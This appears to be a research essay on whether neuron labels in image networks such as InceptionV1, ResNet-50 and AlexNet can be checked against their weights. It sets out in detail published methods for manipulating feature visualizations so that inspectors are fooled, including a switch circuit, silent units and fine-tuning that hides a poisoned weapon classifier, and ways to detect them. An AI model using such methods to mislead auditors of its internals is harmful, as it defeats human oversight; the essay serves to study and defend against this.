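InceptionV1, for example, has to tell apart about a hundred breeds of dog, and Olah and colleagues found that it devotes many units to this task. They traced its dog-head circuit across four layers. For three of them, the units for left-facing and right-facing dogs form two mirrored pathways, which then join in units that respond to either direction. The network could have used a much cruder method, such as detecting eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

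If the labels in this circuit are correct, an earlier unit should excite later units for the same direction, inhibit later units for the opposite direction, and excite later units that accept either. Swapping "left" and "right" in every label would not change these predictions, so the sign of every weight would still fit.

Suppose the weight from "snout facing left" to "head facing left" is +0.8, and the weight from "snout facing right" to the same head unit is −0.5. If the researcher swaps "left" and "right" in all three labels, the +0.8 connects a right-facing snout to a right-facing head, and the −0.5 connects a left-facing snout to a right-facing head. Both signs are still what we'd expect, so the check misses the error. If the researcher had swapped only the head unit's label, both signs would be wrong, and the check would catch the error.

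The positions of the weights make it harder to swap left and right consistently. When an animal faces left, its head is to the left of its neck, so the unit for left-facing heads with necks has its positive weights from heads on the left side of the grid. If the researcher relabels the unit "facing right", those weights are on the wrong side. The swapped labels fit all the evidence only if the grid's horizontal axis is reversed too. A bug in the plotting software could cause this, for example, by flipping every photograph, visualization and grid. The circuit would then look coherent even though every left and right label was wrong.

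### What breaks the tie

To detect the swap, the researcher needs a reference whose meaning doesn't come from the labels, such as the pixels, since the image file determines which column is leftmost. If the labels near the pixels are correct and all the later ones are swapped, some weights must connect correctly labeled units to units with swapped labels, and those weights should fit the labels badly. The earliest units detect edges and textures, for which "facing left" means nothing, so the mismatch would appear only where the network first combines such parts into a snout or a head that faces one way.

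The class outputs also have known meanings, but they don't help here because they can only be used to check distinctions between classes, and a beagle belongs to the same class whichever way it faces. They would reveal a different shared error, such as swapping "dog" and "cat" in every label, because the supposed cat units would then excite the outputs for dog breeds.

Changing the network can also show whether the original or swapped labels are right when both fit the weights equally well. In an edit from Olah's 2020 talk, removing the unit labeled as detecting right-facing heads with necks caused errors on animals facing right. If the labels had been swapped, we would have expected errors on animals facing left. The edit settles the question because anyone can see which way an animal faces without knowing anything about the network.

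Olah's slides give no error rates and do not report how the network did on animals facing left. That comparison is needed because removing units can do damage that has little to do with what they detect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small language model multiple-choice questions about capital cities and set 12 selected units to zero. The model's preference for the correct answer fell by 27%, while zeroing 12 random units had almost no effect. But the preference barely changed when Yavuz replaced the selected units' activations with those from other capital questions. The units had nearly the same activations on every question, and the model apparently relied on that constant signal rather than on facts about capitals stored in the units.

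If removing the dog unit caused errors on right-facing animals but not on left-facing ones, a constant signal would be an unlikely explanation. The edit would still confirm only the direction in the label. Right-facing heads come with right-facing snouts, so removing the unit would cause the same errors if it detected snouts.

### A bias in every picture

Labels can also share an error because they come from the same method. Suppose that feature visualization tends to show shapes even for units that respond mainly to texture. Three units that detect the fur of a muzzle, the fur around the eyes and the fur of a whole head might then be labeled "snout", "eye" and "dog head". Positive weights from the first two units to the third would fit these false labels, since snouts and eyes are parts of heads, but they would fit the true labels just as well. The check can miss a shared error if the false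 labels are related to each other in the same way as the true ones.

*Don't trust your eyes* (2024) provides some evidence that visualizations share a problem. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues built a circuit that plants false visualizations in a network, but they also tested an InceptionV1 that nobody had tampered with. They used units in its last layer, where each unit's class is known. If the visualization of the "cat" unit shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

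They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is high when two images activate a layer's units in a similar order. For each layer they computed the correlation between photographs of the same class (s_same), between photographs of different classes (s_diff), and between visualizations and photographs of the same class (s_vis). They then rescaled the result:

score = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

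A visualization of a cat scores 1 if it is as similar to photographs of cats as they are to one another, and 0 if it is no more similar to them than photographs of airplanes are. For example, with s_same = 0.50, s_diff = 0.30 and s_vis = 0.32, the score is 0.1.

The score, averaged over classes, stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Other similarity measures gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the network processes visualizations and photographs along different paths, and that visualizations therefore don't explain how it processes photographs.

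A visualization may activate a unit through different inputs than photographs do, which could mislead someone reading the weights. Suppose a unit has a weight of +1.0 from unit A and +0.6 from unit B. Its visualization drives A to an activation of 10 and leaves B at zero, while a typical photograph drives A to 0.2 and B to 5. A researcher who labels the unit from its visualization will find that the label fits the largest weight, but on the photograph B supplies 3.0 of the total input of 3.2. The researcher might notice the problem from B's weight if B were labeled correctly, but B's label may come from a visualization with the same bias.

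The test is less informative about the circuits discussed so far. It used only visualizations of last-layer units, which require optimizing through the whole network, while a curve detector's visualization requires optimizing through only a few layers. The score also depends on the gap between s_same and s_diff. If photographs of cats are barely more similar to one another in an early layer than to photographs of airplanes, a low score there is weak evidence about the visualizations. This objection is weaker for the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects.

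Photographs that strongly excite a unit pass the test automatically, because the network processes them like any other photographs. That is a good reason not to label a unit from its visualization alone.

### What the extremes leave out

Geirhos and colleagues also proved several theorems about what anyone can learn from feature visualizations. They treat a unit as a function that takes an image and returns a number. The user sees the images that give the lowest and highest values, along with those two values. The theorems concern whether the user can then predict the function's value on some other image.

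Even a user who knows only the function's lowest and highest values can guess halfway between them and be wrong by at most half the range. The theorems show that no rule can guarantee a smaller error. Whatever rule the user follows, there is a function with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input. The user cannot even reliably tell whether the value is closer to the highest or the lowest. These limits hold even if the user knows that the function is a trained neural network, or that it only rises or only falls.

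Two simple functions of a single input x between 0 and 1, adapted from the proof, show why:

f(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

g(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2x)

The functions f and g both have their lowest value, 0, at x = 0 and their highest value, 1, at x = 1, so they have the same "visualizations". But f stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises, while g rises straight away and reaches 1 at x = 0.5. A user who guesses 0.5 at that point is off by 0.5 for both functions, and any other guess is further off for one of them.

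Showing the user more examples that strongly activate a unit doesn't solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues note that two simple functions could share their top five or ten inputs and still behave very differently on nearby inputs, so the results can be extended to the dataset examples that activate a unit most.

These theorems do not refute the consistency check, because someone who reads the weights has more information than the user in the theorems. The functions f and g are small ReLU networks with different weights and biases, so anyone who can see those numbers can tell the functions apart and compute either one at x = 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues say that visualizations can be reliable only for someone who already knows a lot about the network, and the weights provide that kind of knowledge.

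The weights into a unit show how it depends on the units before it, not directly how it depends on the image. If a researcher knows those earlier units only from their visualizations, the theorems still apply to each of their labels. A weight of +0.9 from a beak detector doesn't show how the beak detector responds to a blurry, half-hidden beak. To find that out, the researcher has to follow the weights all the way to the pixels or observe the earlier units on ordinary photographs.

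The theorems also concern worst-case guarantees. Visualizations may be more reliable for real units than for the functions in the proofs, and participants in the 2020 experiment by Borowski and colleagues predicted responses well above chance after seeing them. The theorems rule out relying on visualizations alone, but they don't establish how often labels are false.

### How many explanations fit one network

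Several explanations may fit a network even when the reader can see every weight. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this with networks small enough to check every possibility. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every unit. Each gate had to fit the unit's activations given the gates already assigned to the units before it, so this was a kind of consistency check with gates as labels. On average, 535.8 interpretations per circuit passed.

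The same activations can fit two different logic gates. Suppose a unit adds its two inputs, giving 0 when both are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. The unit computes OR if a researcher counts any activation above 0.5 as "on", and AND if the cutoff is 1.5. Either label can be correct if the researcher chooses matching labels for the units further along in the network. Méloux and colleagues did not count interpretations that differ only by swapping 0 and 1, so the hundreds of alternatives are more than mirror images like the left–right swap.

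They also tried the opposite approach, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. Both algorithms fit perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. When they increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of interpretations found from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

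It is unclear how much of this carries over to a network like InceptionV1. A network trained only to compute XOR has far more capacity than it needs, which leaves room for many partial copies of the computation. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as gates were added, up to about four. A network that has to recognize 1,000 kinds of object is under much more pressure to use its units efficiently. The label "curve at this angle" also predicts more than "OR" does, including which of 25 positions should have positive weights. However, Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large networks needs to show that it does.

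Recent work on language models suggests that part of the problem remains. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports signs that circuits are not unique in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, although it describes its distinct circuits as implementing identical functions. In a second experiment, Yavuz copied the activations of 12 units from one question into another to change a model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". He did the same for other chains of facts in three models. In 17 of the 28 cases where all 12 units together changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no units in common could each do so alone, so finding one set of units that controls an answer does not rule out another.

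These results are mostly about where a computation happens, and several circuits could support the same label. Some disagreement between labels is also harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation depends on the level of detail a researcher chooses, so there can always be more than one. For example, "dog head" and "snout below two eyes, surrounded by fur" may describe the same unit equally well. But Méloux and colleagues held the level of detail fixed, and many of their explanations still conflicted. Even if a set of labels fits the weights, other, incompatible sets might fit them too.

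### Testing labels on new photographs

Méloux and colleagues suggest several responses, including stricter rules about what an explanation may leave out and using several different tests. A natural additional test is to use a label to predict how the unit will respond to photographs that were not used to choose the label. This can reveal swapped labels, because what a photograph shows, such as a dog facing right, does not depend on the labels.

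The choice of photographs and score matters a lot. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical unit that responds only to pets. Given six photographs, two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the unit fires only on the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Share of activating photographs that fit the label | Share of photographs fitting the label that activate the unit | Overlap |
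|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The overlap is the number of photographs that both fit the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one. Of the three scores, only the overlap singles out "pet". Researchers commonly use dataset examples by looking only at the photographs that activate the unit, which amounts to using the first score and cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal".

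Oikarinen and colleagues ran two tests on 18 scoring methods. They started with labels known or believed to be correct. They then either removed half of the inputs marked as fitting the label, which makes it too narrow, or doubled their number by adding random ones, which makes it too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. Only five methods passed, including the overlap and ordinary correlation between label and activation. The score based only on activating inputs never fell when the label was made too broad. Many other failures occurred because units fire rarely, so a score can be high just from getting the many inactive cases right.

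They also compared the scores on units whose function is known, such as those in the last layer. Correlation was best at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones, averaging 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.67 for the score based only on activating inputs. They recommend testing a label on data that was not used to produce it.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test into an automatic labeling method. The program selects units that respond much more strongly to some photographs than to most. It groups the 20 photographs that excite each unit most and uses a model trained on images and text to propose labels for each group. An image generator then produces new pictures from each label, and the program counts how many excite the unit more than 99% of ordinary photographs do.

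For one unit, the photographs that excited it most strongly made both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" plausible labels. But only 26% of the generated pictures of beards excited the unit that strongly, compared with 98% of the generated pictures of curly coats.

Across a layer of ResNet-50, another image network, 86% of the pictures generated from the method's labels excited the right unit, compared with 58% for an earlier method called CLIP-Dissect. Part of this advantage arises because the program discards labels with below-average rates before calculating the reported average. Without that step, the figure was 73%. Some of the remaining difference may come from leaving out units with no clear preference.

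Generated pictures are also a weaker test than fresh photographs. They show that curly coats excite the unit, but not whether many other things do. Oikarinen and colleagues found that, for this reason, scores based on generated images favor labels that are too narrow. A better sample would include ordinary photographs chosen without regard to the unit's activation. For the dog-fur problem, it should also include furry objects without heads and dogs' heads with little visible fur, since a random sample may contain few of either.

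A person or a model also has to decide which photographs fit each label. If the same model proposes the labels and marks the photographs, the same mistakes can affect both. For example, a model that confused left and right could swap them in every label in the dog-head circuit, then confirm those labels by making the same mistake on new photographs.

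## A planted misleading unit and what its weights reveal

A unit can also be misleading by design. Geirhos and colleagues altered two networks so that the visualizations of some units show things the units ignore in photographs. They imagine a startup that wants to hide part of its model's behavior from a regulator who inspects the model with feature visualization. The startup can change the model but not the inspection method.

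The altered networks are useful for testing the consistency check because Geirhos and colleagues designed the planted units, so they know what each one does and which labels are false. However, they did not test whether someone reading the weights would notice the deception, so the interpretations of the weights below are inferences from the published designs, not experimental results.

### The fooling circuit

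In the example that Geirhos and colleagues use to explain their fooling circuit, unit F is InceptionV1's output for the class "feather". They replace it with a unit A that responds to feathers in photographs but has a visualization of a donut. This takes six units:

- D is an existing unit that responds to donuts.
- F is the original feather unit.
- E is the output of a small added classifier, which is 1 for a natural image and 0 for a feature visualization.
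- B = max(0, D − kE)
- C = max(0, F + kE − k)
- A = B + C

The constant k is large enough for E to switch off B on photographs and C on visualizations. With k = 10 and invented activations, the circuit gives:

| Input | D | F | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Photograph of a donut | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Visualization of a donut | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

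Unit A does not respond to the donut in the photograph but responds strongly to the synthetic one. A synthetic image of feathers would not activate it. With F at 8 and E at 0, C is max(0, 8 − 10), which is zero.

Geirhos and colleagues prove that the circuit works whenever k is at least as large as the activations of D and F. If a photograph raised D to 13, B would be 3 and unit A would start responding to real donuts.

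The classifier's task is easy because the images produced between random noise and the finished visualization don't look much like photographs. It correctly classified 99.49% of images it had not seen in training. It did just as well when Geirhos and colleagues switched off the small shifts and rotations normally applied during optimization, although this changes the visualizations substantially. An inspector is therefore unlikely to expose the circuit by adjusting those settings.

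They then put a copy of the circuit on every output of InceptionV1, so that each class's visualization showed the class 100 places away. The network's top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs it gets right on its first guess, fell from 69.146% to 68.744%. They attribute this loss, about four photographs in a thousand, to the classifier's occasional mistakes. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of 10,000 test photographs, the altered network made the same prediction as the original 99.52% of the time, so measuring accuracy would hardly reveal the change.

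### Following the two paths

An inspector who sees the visualization might label A "donut". That label is clearly wrong even without checking the weights, because A is the output for "feather", a name assigned by people. The deception would be more serious if A were in a middle layer, where units have no official names. The inspector could then look at A's outgoing weights. The later layers would use A just as they used F, so its positive weights would lead to "feather" and perhaps to birds, not to "donut".

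The incoming weights are more ambiguous. A receives input from B and C, B from D, and C from F, all with a weight of +1. A therefore weights a donut path and a feather path equally, and the label "donut" explains only one of them. A is not polysemantic, but the inspector might reasonably conclude that it detects both, since InceptionV1 has real polysemantic units, such as 4e:55, which responds to cats and cars. To rule this out, the inspector has to find out when each path is active.

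That question leads to E, which has the largest weights in the circuit, −10 to B and +10 to C. E is 1 for every photograph, so no object label fits it. Its weights are misleading because they inhibit a donut path and excite a feather path, which suggests that E detects evidence for feathers and against donuts, such as the presence of a bird.

E's position in the network is also strange. Most units this late in InceptionV1 build on textures and object parts detected by earlier layers, but E gets its input from the pixels through a separate stack of layers that joins the main network only near the end. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a photograph detector, because InceptionV1 learned only from photographs. The detector would have responded the same way to every training image, so it would not have helped distinguish any two classes.

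B and C should also look odd to an inspector. The visualization of B should show a donut, but photographs activate B only when the classifier makes a mistake. C responds to photographs of feathers, but its visualization should fail. The optimization starts from noise, where E is 0 and C is far below its threshold, so no small change to the pixels raises C's activation.

The inspector can see all of this only by following the paths back at least as far as D, E and F, and only if D and F are labeled correctly. Their labels are correct here because the circuit doesn't alter their visualizations, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers suggest that future work might build networks in which every unit's visualization misleads. Following the paths would be much less useful in such networks.

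The circuit can also display a picture that no existing unit detects. Geirhos and colleagues made one output's visualization show the *Mona Lisa*. They replaced D with a single filter as large as the whole 224×224 image and stored the painting in the filter's weights, so anyone who plotted those weights would see it.

### How expanded weights hide the switch

An inspector who relied on expanded weights would probably miss E altogether. If we ignore the ReLUs in B and C, as expanded weights do, the circuit becomes

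A = (D − kE) + (F + kE − k) = D + F − k

The expanded weights from D and F to A are both +1, but the weight from E cancels to exactly zero, even though E controls the deception. Judged by these weights, A looks like an ordinary polysemantic unit for donuts and feathers. Voss and colleagues found a similar cancellation in InceptionV1's boundary detectors.

Their suggested remedy, computing the effect on a particular image with the ReLUs in place, works well here. Changing E from 1 to 0 raises A from 0 to 6 on the photograph of the donut and lowers it from 6 to 0 on the photograph of the feather. Reading the weights one layer at a time would also reveal E.

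The size of E's weights is a less dependable clue than it seems. If the classifier produced 100 for photographs instead of 1, weights of −0.1 and +0.1 would have the same effect as −10 and +10 do now, and they would look small beside the +1 from D. An inspector should therefore multiply each weight by the typical activation of the unit it comes from. Someone could hide the switch more thoroughly by dividing its function among many units, none of which would have an unusually large weight or activation.

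Geirhos and colleagues expect this sort of escalation. They say a particular fooling method is easy to detect once people know about it, but that a vast number of methods are possible and each new detector would prompt a new way around it.

### Silent units

The other construction has no classifier and no switch. Geirhos and colleagues took a layer of 512 units in ResNet-50 and added a second branch to each unit. In simplified form, the unit's new activation is

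y + max(0, p − t)

where y is its original activation, p is the response of the added branch to a planted pattern, and t is a threshold that p does not reach on natural images. The second term is then zero for every photograph, which is why they call these branches silent units. Feature visualization usually drives activations far beyond anything photographs produce. Once p passes the threshold, the planted pattern dominates the result.

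The threshold in this example is 50, and the numbers are again invented. A photograph with y = 6 and p = 30 gives a new activation of 6, the same as before. A synthetic image with y = 10 and p = 200 gives 10 + 150 = 160, nearly all of it from the planted pattern.

After the change, all 512 units had nearly identical visualizations, but the network's validation accuracy did not change. Its predictions also stayed the same on all 10,000 photographs in ImageNet-V2 and all 5,878 in NINCO, a collection of photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes. The manipulation also worked in an earlier layer, in several layers at once, and when the optimization started from a photograph instead of noise.

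Silent units depend on a gap between the activations that photographs and visualizations produce. Geirhos and colleagues found a smaller gap in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. A few of its units responded slightly more to some photographs than to their own visualizations. They therefore had to lower the threshold, and accuracy fell from 63.924% to 63.784%. The lower threshold also lets some photographs activate the added branch, which an inspector could detect.

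### Upstream weights and downstream use

Suppose one of the 512 units originally detected dog fur and the planted picture is a flower. The inspector labels the unit "flower" and looks at the weights into it. The added branch computes a response to the flower, so it should have strong positive weights from earlier units that are active on the flower picture, and these weights would support the false label.

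Weights show what could excite a unit, but not whether photographs ever excite it enough to activate it. That depends on the bias, which here is −t, and on how active the earlier units usually are. A diagram that shows only weights leaves both out.

Many normal units, such as the curve detector 3b:379, are inactive most of the time, so a large negative bias would not be suspicious by itself. A branch with large, orderly weights that did not fire on any of 50,000 varied photographs would be more suspicious. The inspector still could not be certain of a deception, because ordinary training sometimes leaves units that never fire.

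The manipulation did not change the unit's outgoing weights, which training set when the unit detected dog fur. They should still connect it to units that detect dogs' heads and dog breeds, which would make no sense for a flower detector. Outgoing weights are usually weaker evidence than incoming ones, but here they are better evidence, because the manipulation changed what excites the unit without changing how later units use its output.

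The conflict is worse because all 512 units have the same picture. If they all detected the same flower, they would carry nearly the same information, and the next layer would gain little from weighting them differently. But the manipulation should leave their outgoing weights as varied as before. A layer that detected only one thing would also seem to be of little use for recognizing 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 has connections that skip some layers, though, so its good accuracy does not prove that this layer carries varied information.

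A more careful manipulator could make the downstream check less useful. Changing one unit instead of 512 would avoid the suspicious repetition. Planting a picture of cat fur on the dog-fur unit would avoid an obvious conflict with the outgoing weights, because many later units that use dog fur could plausibly use cat fur too.

The downstream check also works only because the added branch shares the original unit's outgoing connections. If the planted branch were a separate unit, its designer could connect it to the output for "daisy" with any weight. The unit's activation would be zero on photographs, so the connection would not change their "daisy" scores or reduce accuracy. Someone inspecting the weights would still see what looked like good evidence for the label "flower", but an outgoing weight is evidence of use only if the unit is sometimes active on real photographs.

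It might also help to stop optimizing the visualization at a moderate activation, before the planted branch turns on. Geirhos and colleagues suggest this, but they add that a manipulator who knew about it could adapt.

### Manipulation without added parts

Both constructions require adding either a classifier or an extra branch. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, argue that an auditor would easily spot such additions, especially in a standard network like InceptionV1 or ResNet-50. They did not test this with auditors, but it seems right for a network with a published layout to compare against.

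The Gradient Slingshots method fine-tunes the network, which means adjusting its existing weights through a little more training, without adding any new parts. This training keeps the activations on photographs close to what they were, but changes how the chosen unit responds to the artificial images that feature visualization passes through, so that the optimization ends near a picture the manipulator chose.

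In ResNet-50, Bareeva and colleagues replaced the visualization of the "wolf spider" output with one resembling a photograph of a Dalmatian holding a tennis ball. The new visualization had the dog's eyes, its spotted fur and the green of the ball, but not the photograph's composition.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the network | 76.13% | 75.13% |
| Ability of the unit to pick out wolf spiders | 1.00 | 1.00 |
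| Similarity of the visualization to the Dalmatian picture | 0.53 | 0.69 |

The second row gives the probability that a random photograph of a wolf spider excites the unit more than a random photograph of something else, so chance would give 0.5. The third row gives the similarity between images as measured by CLIP, where identical images would score 1. The method also worked on each of the network's first ten outputs, so the result does not seem to depend on a lucky choice of unit.

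The loss of accuracy is larger than for silent units, and it limits how far a manipulator can go. Pushing harder for a Dalmatian raised the similarity only to 0.72, while accuracy fell to 71.52%. Larger networks could be manipulated with less loss of accuracy. In a series of networks trained on small images, the narrowest lost 30 to 51 percentage points, and the widest lost 2 to 5.

Bareeva and colleagues did not study what someone reading the weights would see, but that person would find no switch or silent branch. When the manipulated unit is in a middle layer, its outgoing weights should still fit its real function as long as the fine-tuning leaves them roughly unchanged. The incoming weights are harder to judge. Bareeva and colleagues think the fine-tuning can teach a unit to respond to parts of the target picture, such as a Dalmatian's fur pattern. If so, the weights from fur detectors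 to the spider unit might have risen slightly. Many slight changes could together redirect the optimization, while each stayed too small to be noticed by a researcher who reads only the largest weights.

An inspector with a copy of the original network could subtract the old weights from the new ones and see exactly what had changed. This might be possible for a public network that somebody has altered, but a regulator examining a company's own model usually has no earlier copy.

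### When the false label fits better

Bareeva and colleagues also built an example in which the consistency check could make matters worse. They trained a small classifier on top of CLIP to decide whether a photograph contains a weapon, but deliberately labeled every assault rifle in the training data "non-weapon". The trained classifier recognized 99.3% of other weapons but classified every assault rifle as "non-weapon".

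One feature inside CLIP responds to assault rifles. It is a weighted combination of units, but an auditor can visualize and label it in the same way as a single unit. In the original system, the visualization clearly shows a rifle. An auditor who then traced the system's decisions would discover the flaw, which is that the system counts rifles as evidence for "non-weapon".

They then applied Gradient Slingshots, and the feature's visualization changed to a gentoo penguin. The system still passed every assault rifle and recognized 98.0% of other weapons. The feature also still perfectly distinguished photographs of rifles from other photographs. The fine-tuning took about five minutes on one graphics processor.

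The feature pushes the final decision toward "non-weapon". A penguin detector should do this, but a rifle detector should push toward "weapon", so the false label "penguin" passes the downstream check and the true label "rifle" fails it.

The check goes wrong because it assumes the network makes sensible use of what it detects, and this classifier learned not to. A mismatch may therefore mean either that the label is wrong or that the label is right and the network has a serious flaw. An auditor who automatically replaced every mismatched label would discard the evidence of the flaw.

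Upstream weights would be more helpful here. A rifle feature should get positive input from earlier features for barrels and magazines, and a penguin feature from ones for beaks and black-and-white plumage. The poisoned training labels affected only the small classifier on top, so they are no reason to expect misleading inputs to the rifle feature. However, the fine-tuning did change CLIP itself, and nobody has reported whether the feature's upstream weights still favor "rifle".

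Silent units and the weapon detector need opposite checks. A silent unit's incoming weights can be consistent with the planted picture even when its outgoing weights are not. In the weapon detector, the outgoing influence is consistent with the penguin, and the incoming weights are the better place to look for the rifle. An inspector who does not know which manipulation to expect needs to check both sets of weights.

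### Comparing the picture with photographs

Bareeva and colleagues propose a simpler defense: looking at the natural photographs that excite the feature most. This should work because their manipulation deliberately preserves the activations on photographs. They compared the top 100 photographs before and after the manipulation. About 91 of the 100 stayed the same for the rifle feature and about 72 for the wolf spider unit, based on the overlap scores they report. No penguins appeared among the top 100 for the rifle feature. An auditor who saw a penguin visualization beside dozens of rifle photographs would know that something was wrong.

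The top 100 photographs for the wolf spider unit included one Dalmatian, in first place. An auditor who looked only at the top photograph would have seen a Dalmatian that agreed with the visualization. The Dalmatian's rank also shows that the unit's behavior on photographs had changed a little, even though its score for picking out wolf spiders stayed at 1.00. One misplaced photograph among tens of thousands is too few to change that score. Bareeva and colleagues therefore recommend looking at a broader sample of the top photographs. They caution that the defense relies on labeled test data and may work less well on unusual images.

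Geirhos and colleagues also advise combining visualizations with photographs, and using visualizations to explore a network rather than to confirm what it does. But they warn that photographs can mislead too. A manipulator could lower the threshold of a silent unit, for example to the 95th percentile of its activations on natural images, so that the planted pattern determines which photographs activate the unit most. The visualization and the top photographs would then support the same wrong label. Photographs that activate the unit only moderately would fall below the threshold and still show what the unit originally detected. The unit's outgoing weights would show this too.

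## Manipulated circuits that still look coherent

In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) changed units' visualizations and top photographs at the same time in real networks, then examined what happened to the circuits behind the altered units. Their experiments seem to be the closest anyone has come to testing the consistency check on a manipulated network, though they did not compare labels with weights.

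They worked mainly with AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, two years before GoogLeNet did. It has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, and its top-ranked label is correct for 56.5% of ImageNet's test photographs.

### Finding a circuit by attribution

Nanfack and colleagues found their circuits automatically with the method from *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*. A researcher chooses a unit to explain, called the circuit head. A program then scores every kernel (the small grid of weights between two units) that could influence the head, keeps the kernels with the highest scores, and sets the others to zero.

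A kernel's score, or attribution, is the average over its weights of

|w × ∂f/∂w|

where w is a weight, f is the head's activation, and ∂f/∂w is the rate at which f changes when w changes. The program adds up the scores from many photographs. If a kernel connects directly to the head, the derivative is simply the earlier unit's activation, so the score is the size of the kernel's contribution. For a kernel further back, the derivative also depends on the later weights between it and the head. A large weight that can reach the head only through a weak connection therefore gets a low score.

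Here are three invented kernels, each with a single weight and a direct connection to the head:

| Kernel | Weight | Activation of the earlier unit | Contribution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +1 | 2 | +2 | 2 |
| Q | −1 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| R | +3 | 0.1 | +0.3 | 0.3 |

A program that keeps two of them will rightly drop R, which hardly affects the head despite having the largest weight. But P and Q get the same score although one excites the head and the other inhibits it. The consistency check requires those signs, so a researcher would have to look them up in the network itself.

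The kind of rescaling that could make the weights of the fooling circuit's switch look small does not affect these scores, because the derivative grows by the same factor as the weight shrinks. If a kernel's score changes, something in the computation has changed too.

To test whether a circuit preserves the head's behavior, researchers run photographs through both the circuit and the full network and correlate the head's activations in the two. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* reports this test on 60 randomly chosen units in each of several networks, with 2,000 photographs. Circuits chosen by attribution preserved the head's behavior better than circuits chosen by weight size alone, although some heads needed many more kernels than others.

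### ProxPulse: changing both kinds of evidence

The first manipulation, ProxPulse, fine-tunes a network so that all the units in one layer respond strongly to two target photographs and to images very close to them. It aims to draw both the visualizations and the top photographs toward the targets while keeping the network's predictions nearly the same. Geirhos and colleagues and Bareeva and colleagues had tried to manipulate only the visualizations.

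ProxPulse manipulated the layer so that most of its units had nearly the same visualization, and most had the same top photographs too.

| Layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Rank correlation of photographs, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, conv5 | 56.5% | 56.0% | 0.75 |
| AlexNet, conv4 | 56.5% | 55.7% | −0.28 |
| ResNet-50, an early layer | 80.3% | 79.6% | −0.38 |

The last column is Kendall's rank correlation, averaged over the units in the layer. It compares which photograph in each pair excites a unit more before and after the manipulation. The correlation is the share of pairs that kept their order minus the share that reversed it, so 0.75 means that about 87% of pairs kept their order. The units in conv5 therefore still ranked most photographs much as before, and their new visualizations were misleading. As with silent units, photographs that excite these units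 only moderately should still show what they detect.

In conv4 only about 36% of pairs kept their order. The units there now responded to photographs quite differently, so their new visualizations may be partly accurate. This makes conv5 the better place to look for misleading units. Bareeva and colleagues similarly object that ProxPulse preserves the network's final predictions but not its internal activations, so it may change the unit as well as its visualization.

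Bareeva and colleagues also tried ProxPulse on the "wolf spider" output of ResNet-50, with a Dalmatian as the target. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 69.0% with one setting and to 58.5% with another, and the visualization came barely closer to the target. The comparison may be unfair to ProxPulse, because they were testing it against their own method on a task they had already used for that method. Still, the small accuracy losses in the table may not hold for every unit and target.

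### What ProxPulse left in place

Nanfack and colleagues drew the circuit for unit conv5:37 before and after they applied ProxPulse to conv5, showing the four highest-ranked units in each earlier layer. The visualization of conv5:37 changed completely, but at least two of the four units in each earlier layer remained, and most of those kept similar visualizations.

This is much more overlap than chance would produce. The smallest convolutional layer in their version of AlexNet has 64 units, and two random sets of four units from that layer would share two or more less than 2% of the time. The kernel rankings also stayed strongly correlated across ten randomly chosen heads in conv5. Nanfack and colleagues found similar results when they manipulated conv4.

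This is a good reason to inspect circuits as well as single units. If a wheel detector's visualization and top photographs now show parrots, the upstream units for arcs and spokes are still evidence against the label "parrot".

However, the visualization of one upstream unit, conv3:151, came to look very similar to the head's new one. This unit stayed in the circuit, though its connection to the head was not the strongest. In the parrot example, it would seem to support the false label while several other upstream units contradicted it, so a researcher who checked only that unit would be misled again.

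When Nanfack and colleagues pruned the circuit further, keeping only 30% of the kernels, the visualization of conv5:37 looked like the original again. This is probably because the attribution scores come from ordinary photographs. Kernels that matter for the planted image but contribute little on photographs get low scores, so the program removes them first.

An inspector could use this effect to test for manipulation without labels or an earlier copy of the network, by pruning the circuit, visualizing the head again, and checking whether the picture changes. But Nanfack and colleagues illustrate the effect with only two heads and do not report how often pruning changes the visualization of a normal unit. If it often does, a change would be weak evidence of manipulation.

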